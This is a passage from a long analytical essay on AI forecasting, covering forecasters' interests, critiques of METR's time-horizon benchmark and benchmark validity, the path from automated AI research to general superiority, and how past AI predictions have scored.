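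| Investors in start-ups | The value of companies that rules might burden | AI is valuable, and its dangers are exaggerated |
| Chip sellers | Sales, including exports | Demand will keep growing, and restrictions are unnecessary |
| Well-known sceptics | Reputation and readers | AI is much less capable than it seems |
| Safety researchers | Grants, jobs and influence | AI will soon be powerful and dangerous |

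Andreessen's accusation is an example, because his firm funds young companies, which a cartel would shut out. Masnick adds that many investors who said Biden's fairly mild order would destroy American innovation have defended President Trump's much harsher treatment of Anthropic's models, or kept quiet about it. Their objections may have depended more on who was regulating than on the regulation itself.

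Bender and Hanna have hosted a podcast mocking AI hype since 2022, and would find it embarrassing to announce that the technology had become as capable as its sellers claimed. CAIS exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it would have little purpose if there were none. People also have motives besides money. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, believes safety researchers are sincere but suspects they also find it thrilling to imagine themselves in a battle for humanity's survival.

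Most of those in the table with commercial interests benefit if people believe that AI is both very capable and reasonably safe. Warning customers that a product might kill them is therefore unlikely to help a company sell it, unless the company also presents itself as the one that can be trusted to build it.

### Cases the explanation fits badly

Self-interest is most convincing as an explanation when company leaders make the claims. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Martin Hellman, who won a Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) for work on cryptography. Hellman had no AI product to promote. Another signatory, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, left a job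 at Google over fears about AI in the month the statement was released. Hinton has attributed some of this concern to being "mildly depressed", which may be a source of non-commercial bias.

Employees who resign to warn people are another difficulty. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune (2026) article quotes his view that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Several other researchers have left AI companies with similar warnings. They may gain attention or keep valuable shares, but they give up a salary and criticise the companies that their warnings supposedly advertise. Their resignations are good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because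 people who already feared AI may have been more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

An open letter against Anthropic is the hardest case to explain. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports CAIS's more specific charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its promises to pause development whether or not competitors did, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

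More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including some with competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. Others, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious stake. The signatories also include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Another signatory, the philosopher Émile Torres, has argued that much of the optimism about AI rests on an authoritarian ideology.

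These people all accept that Anthropic profits from talking about safety, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Soares can believe that Anthropic uses its warnings as marketing and that the danger is real, while Verdon can agree about the marketing but not the danger. Anthropic's interests help explain why its warnings reach so many people, and may be a reason to trust the company less. But we can't tell from those interests, or from Verdon's interest in faster development, whether the warnings are true.

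## Whether benchmark trends measure the ability being predicted

Knowing who profits from a forecast doesn't show whether it is right. If the forecast extends a trend in test scores, its reliability depends heavily on what the tests measure. A driving school whose pupils score twice as well on the written theory test can't conclude that they drive twice as well. Likewise, a forecaster who predicts from rising scores on programming tests that AI will be able to do a programmer's job has to show that higher scores go with better performance on the job.

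### What a score stands for

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examines how the makers of language-model benchmarks handle construct validity.

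A benchmark consists of an ability to be measured, a task and a way of scoring. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is reasoning in several steps, the task is to answer school word problems, and a model scores a point if its answer matches the correct one exactly. A task can fail to measure the intended ability in ways that are easy to miss. If a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, and a model that does well may still fail on larger numbers.

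Bean and colleagues used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 522. From these, 29 specialists selected and read 445 papers, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Almost all had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistics to show how uncertain their comparisons were, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

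These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately. They describe benchmarks in general and don't cover METR's time horizon, which came out too late for the review. The time horizon does better than most benchmarks on some of these points. METR timed people on the same tasks it gave models, whereas only about a third of the reviewed papers compared models with people at all. METR also publishes an uncertainty interval with each estimate. The time horizon is weaker on how closely its tasks resemble the job.

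### Objections to the time horizon

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised METR's graph in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after it appeared in 2025. They praised the care METR had taken over its problems but argued that the vertical axis makes little sense, because how long a task takes people depends on many things besides how hard it is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. They thought someone could assemble one set of word-counting and question-answering tasks averaging 30 seconds for people, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would pass half of each. If so, GPT-4's published horizon of four minutes mostly reflects METR's choice of tasks.

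Fithian found that across METR's 228 tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, except between two and thirty minutes, where the relationship is flat. On other tasks the relationship can disappear. In January METR (2026) published a list of the method's limitations by Thomas Kwa, one of its main authors. The list includes a result that Kwa still can't explain. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between what a job paid and a model's chance of completing it, although pay should roughly follow the hours of work.

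Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. So Marcus and Davis are right that no single number describes what a model can do. But the graph can still support predictions about tasks like METR's, although they doubted that too.

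Witkin's *Against the METR graph* focuses on the people whose times define the scale. For the main group of 97 tasks, METR used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, by engineers it had found mostly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This suggests the human times are too long, and METR agrees that they probably are.

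METR replies that the doubling time matters most, and that it doesn't change if every human time is too long by the same factor. Witkin answers that the factor may not be the same. Experts might finish a long job much faster than other people, but they can't save much time on a five-second task. Correcting the times would then shorten long tasks more than short ones, and growth would look slower. METR expects even this kind of error to have little effect, because its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000.

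A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be larger than that. Going from two seconds in 2019 to o3's 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings. Suppose the two-second figure is right but the 110 minutes is 5 to 18 times too long, because METR found that contractors took that many times longer than the people who maintained its code. Then there were only 7.5 to 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time rises from seven months to between nine and eleven. If that slower trend continues from o3's corrected horizon, models reach month-long tasks roughly three to six years later than in the original projection. This is close to a worst case, and horizons still grow exponentially, but the delay is much longer than it would be if the error affected all tasks equally.

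Witkin also worries that some of the answers were in the models' training data. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify in the main group, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. If newer models have memorized more of this material, that explains part of their improvement.

The tasks are also tidy. A computer could score all of them, and a single mistake could ruin the work in very few. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. METR found that models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, but it also reports that success drops substantially when people judge all of an AI's work instead of relying on automatic checks. Kwa explains that this is hard to fix because AI companies can train models on anything a computer can score, so testers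 who don't want to overestimate real performance have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

METR's time horizons are mocked most for using a 50% success rate, though METR finds very similar trends at 80%. Still, some jobs aren't worth handing to an AI until it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't halve the work left for people, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, and almost none could be faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

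Errors in timing contractors can distort the pace of growth measured by METR's tests, but they can't explain why a 2026 model passes tasks that every 2023 model failed. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the tests. The criticisms are a stronger objection to reading a time horizon of a week as the ability to do a week of somebody's job.

### Why measurement is getting harder

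In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The difficulty in measuring them is largely a result of the rapid improvement. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs many tasks that are shorter than the horizon and many that are longer. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The best models now have horizons of about a working week. When a model passes nearly every task, one or two lucky passes on the few remaining long tasks can change its estimated horizon by many hours, which is why Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate from March literally.

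METR can add longer tasks, but somebody has to time people doing them. Three successful attempts at a month-long task take about 500 hours. At the hourly rates Witkin reports, those attempts cost $25,000 to $50,000 before bonuses and failed attempts, so 30 such tasks would cost around a million dollars. The attempts also take at least a month, and the best models' horizons grow by about a fifth in that time.

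Estimating how long a task would take is cheaper than measuring it. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in the version of the tests that Fithian reanalysed. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The data are therefore weakest for the most recent part of the trend, which matters most to forecasters.

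Long tasks are also harder to define. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Most work that takes months involves other people, but METR's tasks were self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or it might need regular feedback from a manager. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of the tests included interaction with a person.

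### Mathematics as a test of transfer

Mathematics offers a way to check whether high scores carry over to real work, because AI now has both high scores and real work in the field. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When it came out in late 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them, and by September 2026 the best score was 94%. Someone could have accepted the scores and still predicted that AI would contribute nothing new to mathematics, because a person can excel at exams without ever having an original idea.

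That prediction appears to have failed. In 2023, FunSearch, a system that pairs a language model with an automated evaluator, found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than any previously known. The model couldn't have memorized this construction from its training data, because nobody had found it before. The result is some evidence that language models have abilities beyond memory and exam technique, although the search procedure also contributed and the result doesn't show how well benchmark scores measure those abilities.

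They are weaker evidence about how often AI succeeds at original work. The public rarely hears about the problems AI tries and fails to solve, so we have no success rate to compare with the 94%. People were also involved. According to Williams, a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so we can't infer from it what Claude would have done alone.

Progress in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, mainly because a computer can check a mathematical proof. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has a 1% chance of being correct. If the model makes 500 attempts and a reliable checker picks out one that passes, it has a 99% chance of success. Without a checker, a person who can't tell good attempts from bad has only a 1% chance of choosing a correct one. Checking also helps in training, since developers can automatically reward a model for every correct answer.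 For this reason, Epoch AI warned that the recent acceleration, which it found mainly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

### Work with no checkable answer

METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America reported that models failed to design a useful test and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whose own tests had found a similar weakness, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

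A forecast depends more on how fast a weakness is shrinking than on how large it is today, and the evidence about that speed conflicts. METR's early finding that models improved as fast on messy tasks as on cleaner ones suggests that progress on messy tasks lags by a fixed delay, but Naam thinks the gap is growing. Naam infers from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real research inside the company. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

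It makes a large difference whether real work trails the tests by a fixed delay or falls further behind. If both horizons double every four months, the 33-fold gap that Naam found when comparing the same models puts real work five doublings, or about 20 months, behind the tests. If the test horizon keeps that pace but real work doubles only every eight months, the gap will be 264-fold after two years. Four months of figures from one company can't establish which is right, and Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates converted from another index. But more data of this kind could settle the question, and we would learn a lot from a few more releases.

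### From automated research to general superiority

An AI that fully automated AI research might still not be better than people at everything else. The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for an AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. In a recent update, its forecasters put the chance of such an AI existing by the end of 2027 at 35–65%. They relied partly on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as before.

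Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this is evidence about only one of the two steps. The evidence makes a superhuman AI researcher more likely, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. The assessment didn't cover whether such a researcher would soon produce an AI better than experts in every field. People who expect slower progress mostly doubt that second step, because they think a lack of data from outside AI research would hold it back. An automated researcher can run experiments on language models inside the data centre, but it can't learn how patients respond to a new treatment without data from outside. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have studied it closely.

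As an invented example, suppose the METR assessment raises two people's probability for the first step from 40% to 80%. One gives the second step a 50% chance once the first has happened, so their probability for both steps rises from 20% to 40%. The other gives it a 10% chance, so theirs rises from 4% to 8%. Evidence for the first step makes the whole route more likely, so Tadepalli overstates the point in a heading that calls Anthropic's acceleration evidence "only" about automated research. But that evidence gives the second person no reason to move from 10% towards 50%, and the two people disagree mostly about the second step.

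Forecasters who expect a machine that surpasses people at AI research to lead soon to one that surpasses them at everything need more than the old argument for an "intelligence explosion". elsiejang1 quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to such an explosion. Good's argument starts with the more capable machine, so forecasters need a further reason to expect that the first will soon lead to it.

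Their reason is that making AI good at new fields is itself a problem in AI research. In the AI Futures Model, the step from superhuman researcher to general superiority is another research milestone, which automated researchers would reach faster than people would. Erdil's argument about the brain gives this some support, because automated researchers might find a way for AI to learn as efficiently as a person does. AI could then learn from fewer patients or court cases.

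Recent results have made some forecasters more confident that AI research will keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But both describe progress inside an AI company, where a shortage of medical or legal data might never show up. The Georgetown workshop report that elsiejang1 quotes gives the opposing view that if the tasks AI is now automating are unusually easy to describe and assess, automating them quickly only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

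The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but we can't infer from it whether automated researchers would need six months or twenty years to find out how it works. A forecast for 2027 depends on the time being closer to six months. Forecasters could make the disagreement much clearer by giving separate probabilities for the two steps.

### Observations that would separate the views

The Georgetown workshop suggested watching how AI does on long and messy tasks, whether it can keep learning from experience, and how far it advances through research skills, from engineering up to choosing a strategy. Most of these would measure progress on the first step. The most useful evidence for the second would come from long, loosely specified jobs outside AI research, judged by people who don't work for the companies.

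Suppose an independent group commissions 30 jobs in fields such as law, engineering and public administration, each of which takes an expert about a month. It gives each job to both an expert and an AI. Other experts then choose the result they would rather use, without knowing who produced it. If the AI wins half the comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Thirty jobs are therefore too few to detect a small improvement, but enough to detect a rise from winning one in ten to winning half. A hundred jobs would narrow the margin to about 10 points.

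The group would need to repeat the exercise as AI research sped up. If the forecasters are right, scores should start rising faster soon after research speeds up, even in fields where companies have collected little new data. If research runs at several times its old speed for a year and these scores keep improving at their old pace, the second step is probably much slower than the AI Futures Model assumes. If scores in a field rose only after companies had spent heavily on data from it, that would also favour the sceptics, since it would mean that data had been the bottleneck.

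The workshop's report also recommends tracking whom AI companies employ. A company that has built a superhuman AI researcher should need few human ones, so if it keeps hiring them at high salaries, it probably hasn't completed even that first step.

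## How past forecasts of AI have fared

People have to choose between forecasters partly by how their earlier forecasts turned out. Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the best-known early predictions gave dates that were far too early. More recently, most forecasts of AI test scores have been too low.

### Always twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon followed the prediction about chess with a bolder one, writing that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. All these deadlines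 passed without such a machine.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates were often 50 years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two jokes about the field. The first is that AI researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy. The second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong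 and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting the date.

That comparison rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's public data don't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" meant the prediction rested on expert intuition instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

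Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. People working specifically on AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but the groups do seem to differ, possibly because optimists are more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists that as one of two plausible biases towards early dates. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

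People also remember some predictions better than others. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, most of whom thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The majority was right, and the survey included many more people than made the famous predictions of that period, but hardly anyone quotes it. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

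After Grace's correction, every group except the outsiders still favored dates about 20 years away. This is a reason to distrust such a date, but not to assume it is wrong, because forecasters who always say "twenty years" will eventually be right. A 20-year forecast made in 2010 was for 2030, and we don't yet know whether it was right.

Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor predictions, one that doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. Experts do best at tasks they repeat often, with quick feedback on their mistakes. Feedback on a predicted year for human-level AI may take decades, but it comes within months for a prediction of next year's test scores. Forecasts of test scores are therefore a better way to find out whether anyone is good at forecasting AI.

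### Scoring a probability

When a forecast is a probability, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

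In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did, so their forecast scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. The AI experts in the tournament gave 8.6% and scored 0.84. Both groups would have done much better by saying 50%. These scores are unusually bad compared with the averages that *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives for ForecastBench, a large set of questions about real events: 0.11 for superforecasters and 0.15 for the public.

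One bad forecast doesn't prove much, since an event with a true probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times. But the superforecasters also underestimated progress on three benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the tournament's organisers, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of all four questions, and the experts gave 24.6%.

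The experts gave each of the four results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so the true combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

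The tournament's 172 questions also covered subjects such as weapons and energy. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of them, and on those 38 superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated at least one technology, carbon dioxide removal. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

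Two simple methods, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. This supports the people who extrapolate, but many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits both methods.

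### Forecasts that were too slow

The biggest recent forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 1,580 answered (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median date for an AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems.

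The surveyed researchers' forecast was 28 years too late on a question about their own field. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, but these respondents were not nearly optimistic enough. Their error is partly excusable, since Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can date, because it takes an insight and not just steady work. Even Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave an AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86.

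The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has asked AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts every month or so since the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This was a reasonable forecast for a yes-or-no question, with a Brier score of 0.16. The score doesn't measure timing, though, and the event happened 14 years before the deadline.

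LEAP's experts also forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of that article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had in effect predicted two for 2026, which made their forecast too low by three problems.

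The panel's error is clearer in its forecasts of METR's time horizon. On 20 April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A doubling time of seven months produces almost exactly those figures. The faster trend since 2024, with a doubling every four months, would have given about 6.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd forecast six hours, and attributes the errors in his other forecasts largely to assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

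When the superforecasters were asked again after nine months how large an effect AI will have by 2040, they raised their answers about twice as much as the experts did. Their median year for AGI, if it comes this century, is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

Some forecasters who expected rapid progress did well. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

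| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
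| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were very close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some forecasters who were too low on Cybench had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, so part of that error came from misjudging what companies would disclose rather than what AI would be able to do.

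Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 covered specific tasks as well as benchmarks. In each of five subjects, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), gives the results as of 13 August. AI had done two of the easier tasks, playing a video game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple game from a one-paragraph request. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done one, producing a publishable mathematics paper, but was nowhere near doing another, organising a wedding for 100 guests.

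Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. The count alone is less striking, since the probabilities implied that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it had done three or four by mid-August. AI was clearly ahead of the forecast in mathematics and roughly on schedule in organising events and making videos. Cotra also warns that tasks which are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so a list of such tasks may overstate what AI can do.

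Todd compared different groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which measures to discuss after seeing the results, but LEAP's organisers had fixed many of the questions in advance, so he had limited room to pick favourable ones.

### Forecasts that were too fast

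Predictions by company leaders look much worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five. The prediction that an AI would win Olympiad gold came true on time, and the other four failed.

One failed forecast was Elon Musk's guess in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the same prediction with a later date. The wording did change, but the deadline slipped by 24 months in the 28 months between the two predictions. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

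Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. The website counts both predictions as failures, along with Sam Altman's expectation that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Todd and the website can both be right about company leaders, because they measure different things. The website records whether an event happened by its deadline, while Todd measures how late it was. If AI reached some milestone in 15 months when a leader had predicted six, the website would count a failure and Todd would count a small delay. The website also selects prominent predictions, which are likely to be bold.

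Todd suggests that people should have read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. It isn't clear that this works for longer forecasts. Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was 29 months away when he set it. Multiplying that by up to three gives a range from March 2028 to January 2033, which is too wide to help much with planning.

Sceptics have also been wrong. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

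The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measures its forecasters chose, though its error was much smaller than Musk's. The forecasters checked their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months. The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. The average across the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the forecasters thought gave that subject too much weight.

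Results varied a lot between measures. The scenario predicted that AI would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The forecasters graded their own work, which is a reason for some caution, though they published every prediction and result and gave themselves a fairly poor mark.

Events have since moved closer to the scenario. Todd cites a later estimate that they were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI is already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Within a year, the scenario went from looking too fast to looking too slow on the measure its authors care about most.

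### What exactly did they predict?

Several of these grades depend on wording. The website lists Hinton's prediction as "Radiologists obsolete", but software could read scans better than radiologists without making them obsolete, because they also perform procedures and advise other doctors. Amodei's prediction didn't specify whose code he meant, and he later said that it had come true inside Anthropic. Both predictions were still wrong as most listeners understood them, but Hinton's error was partly about what doctors do, and not only about how fast AI is improving.

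Whether *AI 2027* forecast time horizons accurately also depends on which curve counts as its forecast. METR's measurements rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the forecasters had published. Cotra, who had predicted that AI would write a publishable paper, had to decide whether proving a new theorem was enough. Several people who replied to Cotra on X doubted that AI could explain its own proofs well enough, but Cotra counted the theorem because the prediction was meant to be about the mathematics.

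The people who run a survey can misreport its results. *Introducing LEAP* stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outdo any human software engineer. A reader objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would also be certain that most of the panel would not. The organisers later corrected the description.

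The wording of a question also changes people's answers. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the survey, describes the later date as when all occupations become "fully automatable". That depends on what machines could do, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The two answers can't both be good forecasts, and the gap between them is much longer than most of the disagreements people use such surveys to settle. Likewise, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

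Analysts also make choices when they turn survey answers into a single date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers in these surveys give probabilities for a few specific years, so an analyst must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives 10%, averaging their answers produces a 50% chance by 2040, which neither of them believes.

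### What a good record is worth

People who expected rapid progress have recently been more accurate about AI test scores. Williams, who doubts that AI will transform society within a few years, accepts this and adds that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Explicit methods have also done better than intuition. In the 2022 tournament, individuals couldn't beat a trend line. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) had similarly found in case studies that models did better than expert judgement and that experts were generally overconfident.

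But nearly all the recent forecasts cover the same few years, in which progress sped up. Someone who knew nothing about AI and always predicted faster progress would have done well between 2022 and 2026 and badly between 1957 and 1990. A forecaster who also correctly predicted a slowdown would deserve much more trust, but progress has not slowed since these surveys began.

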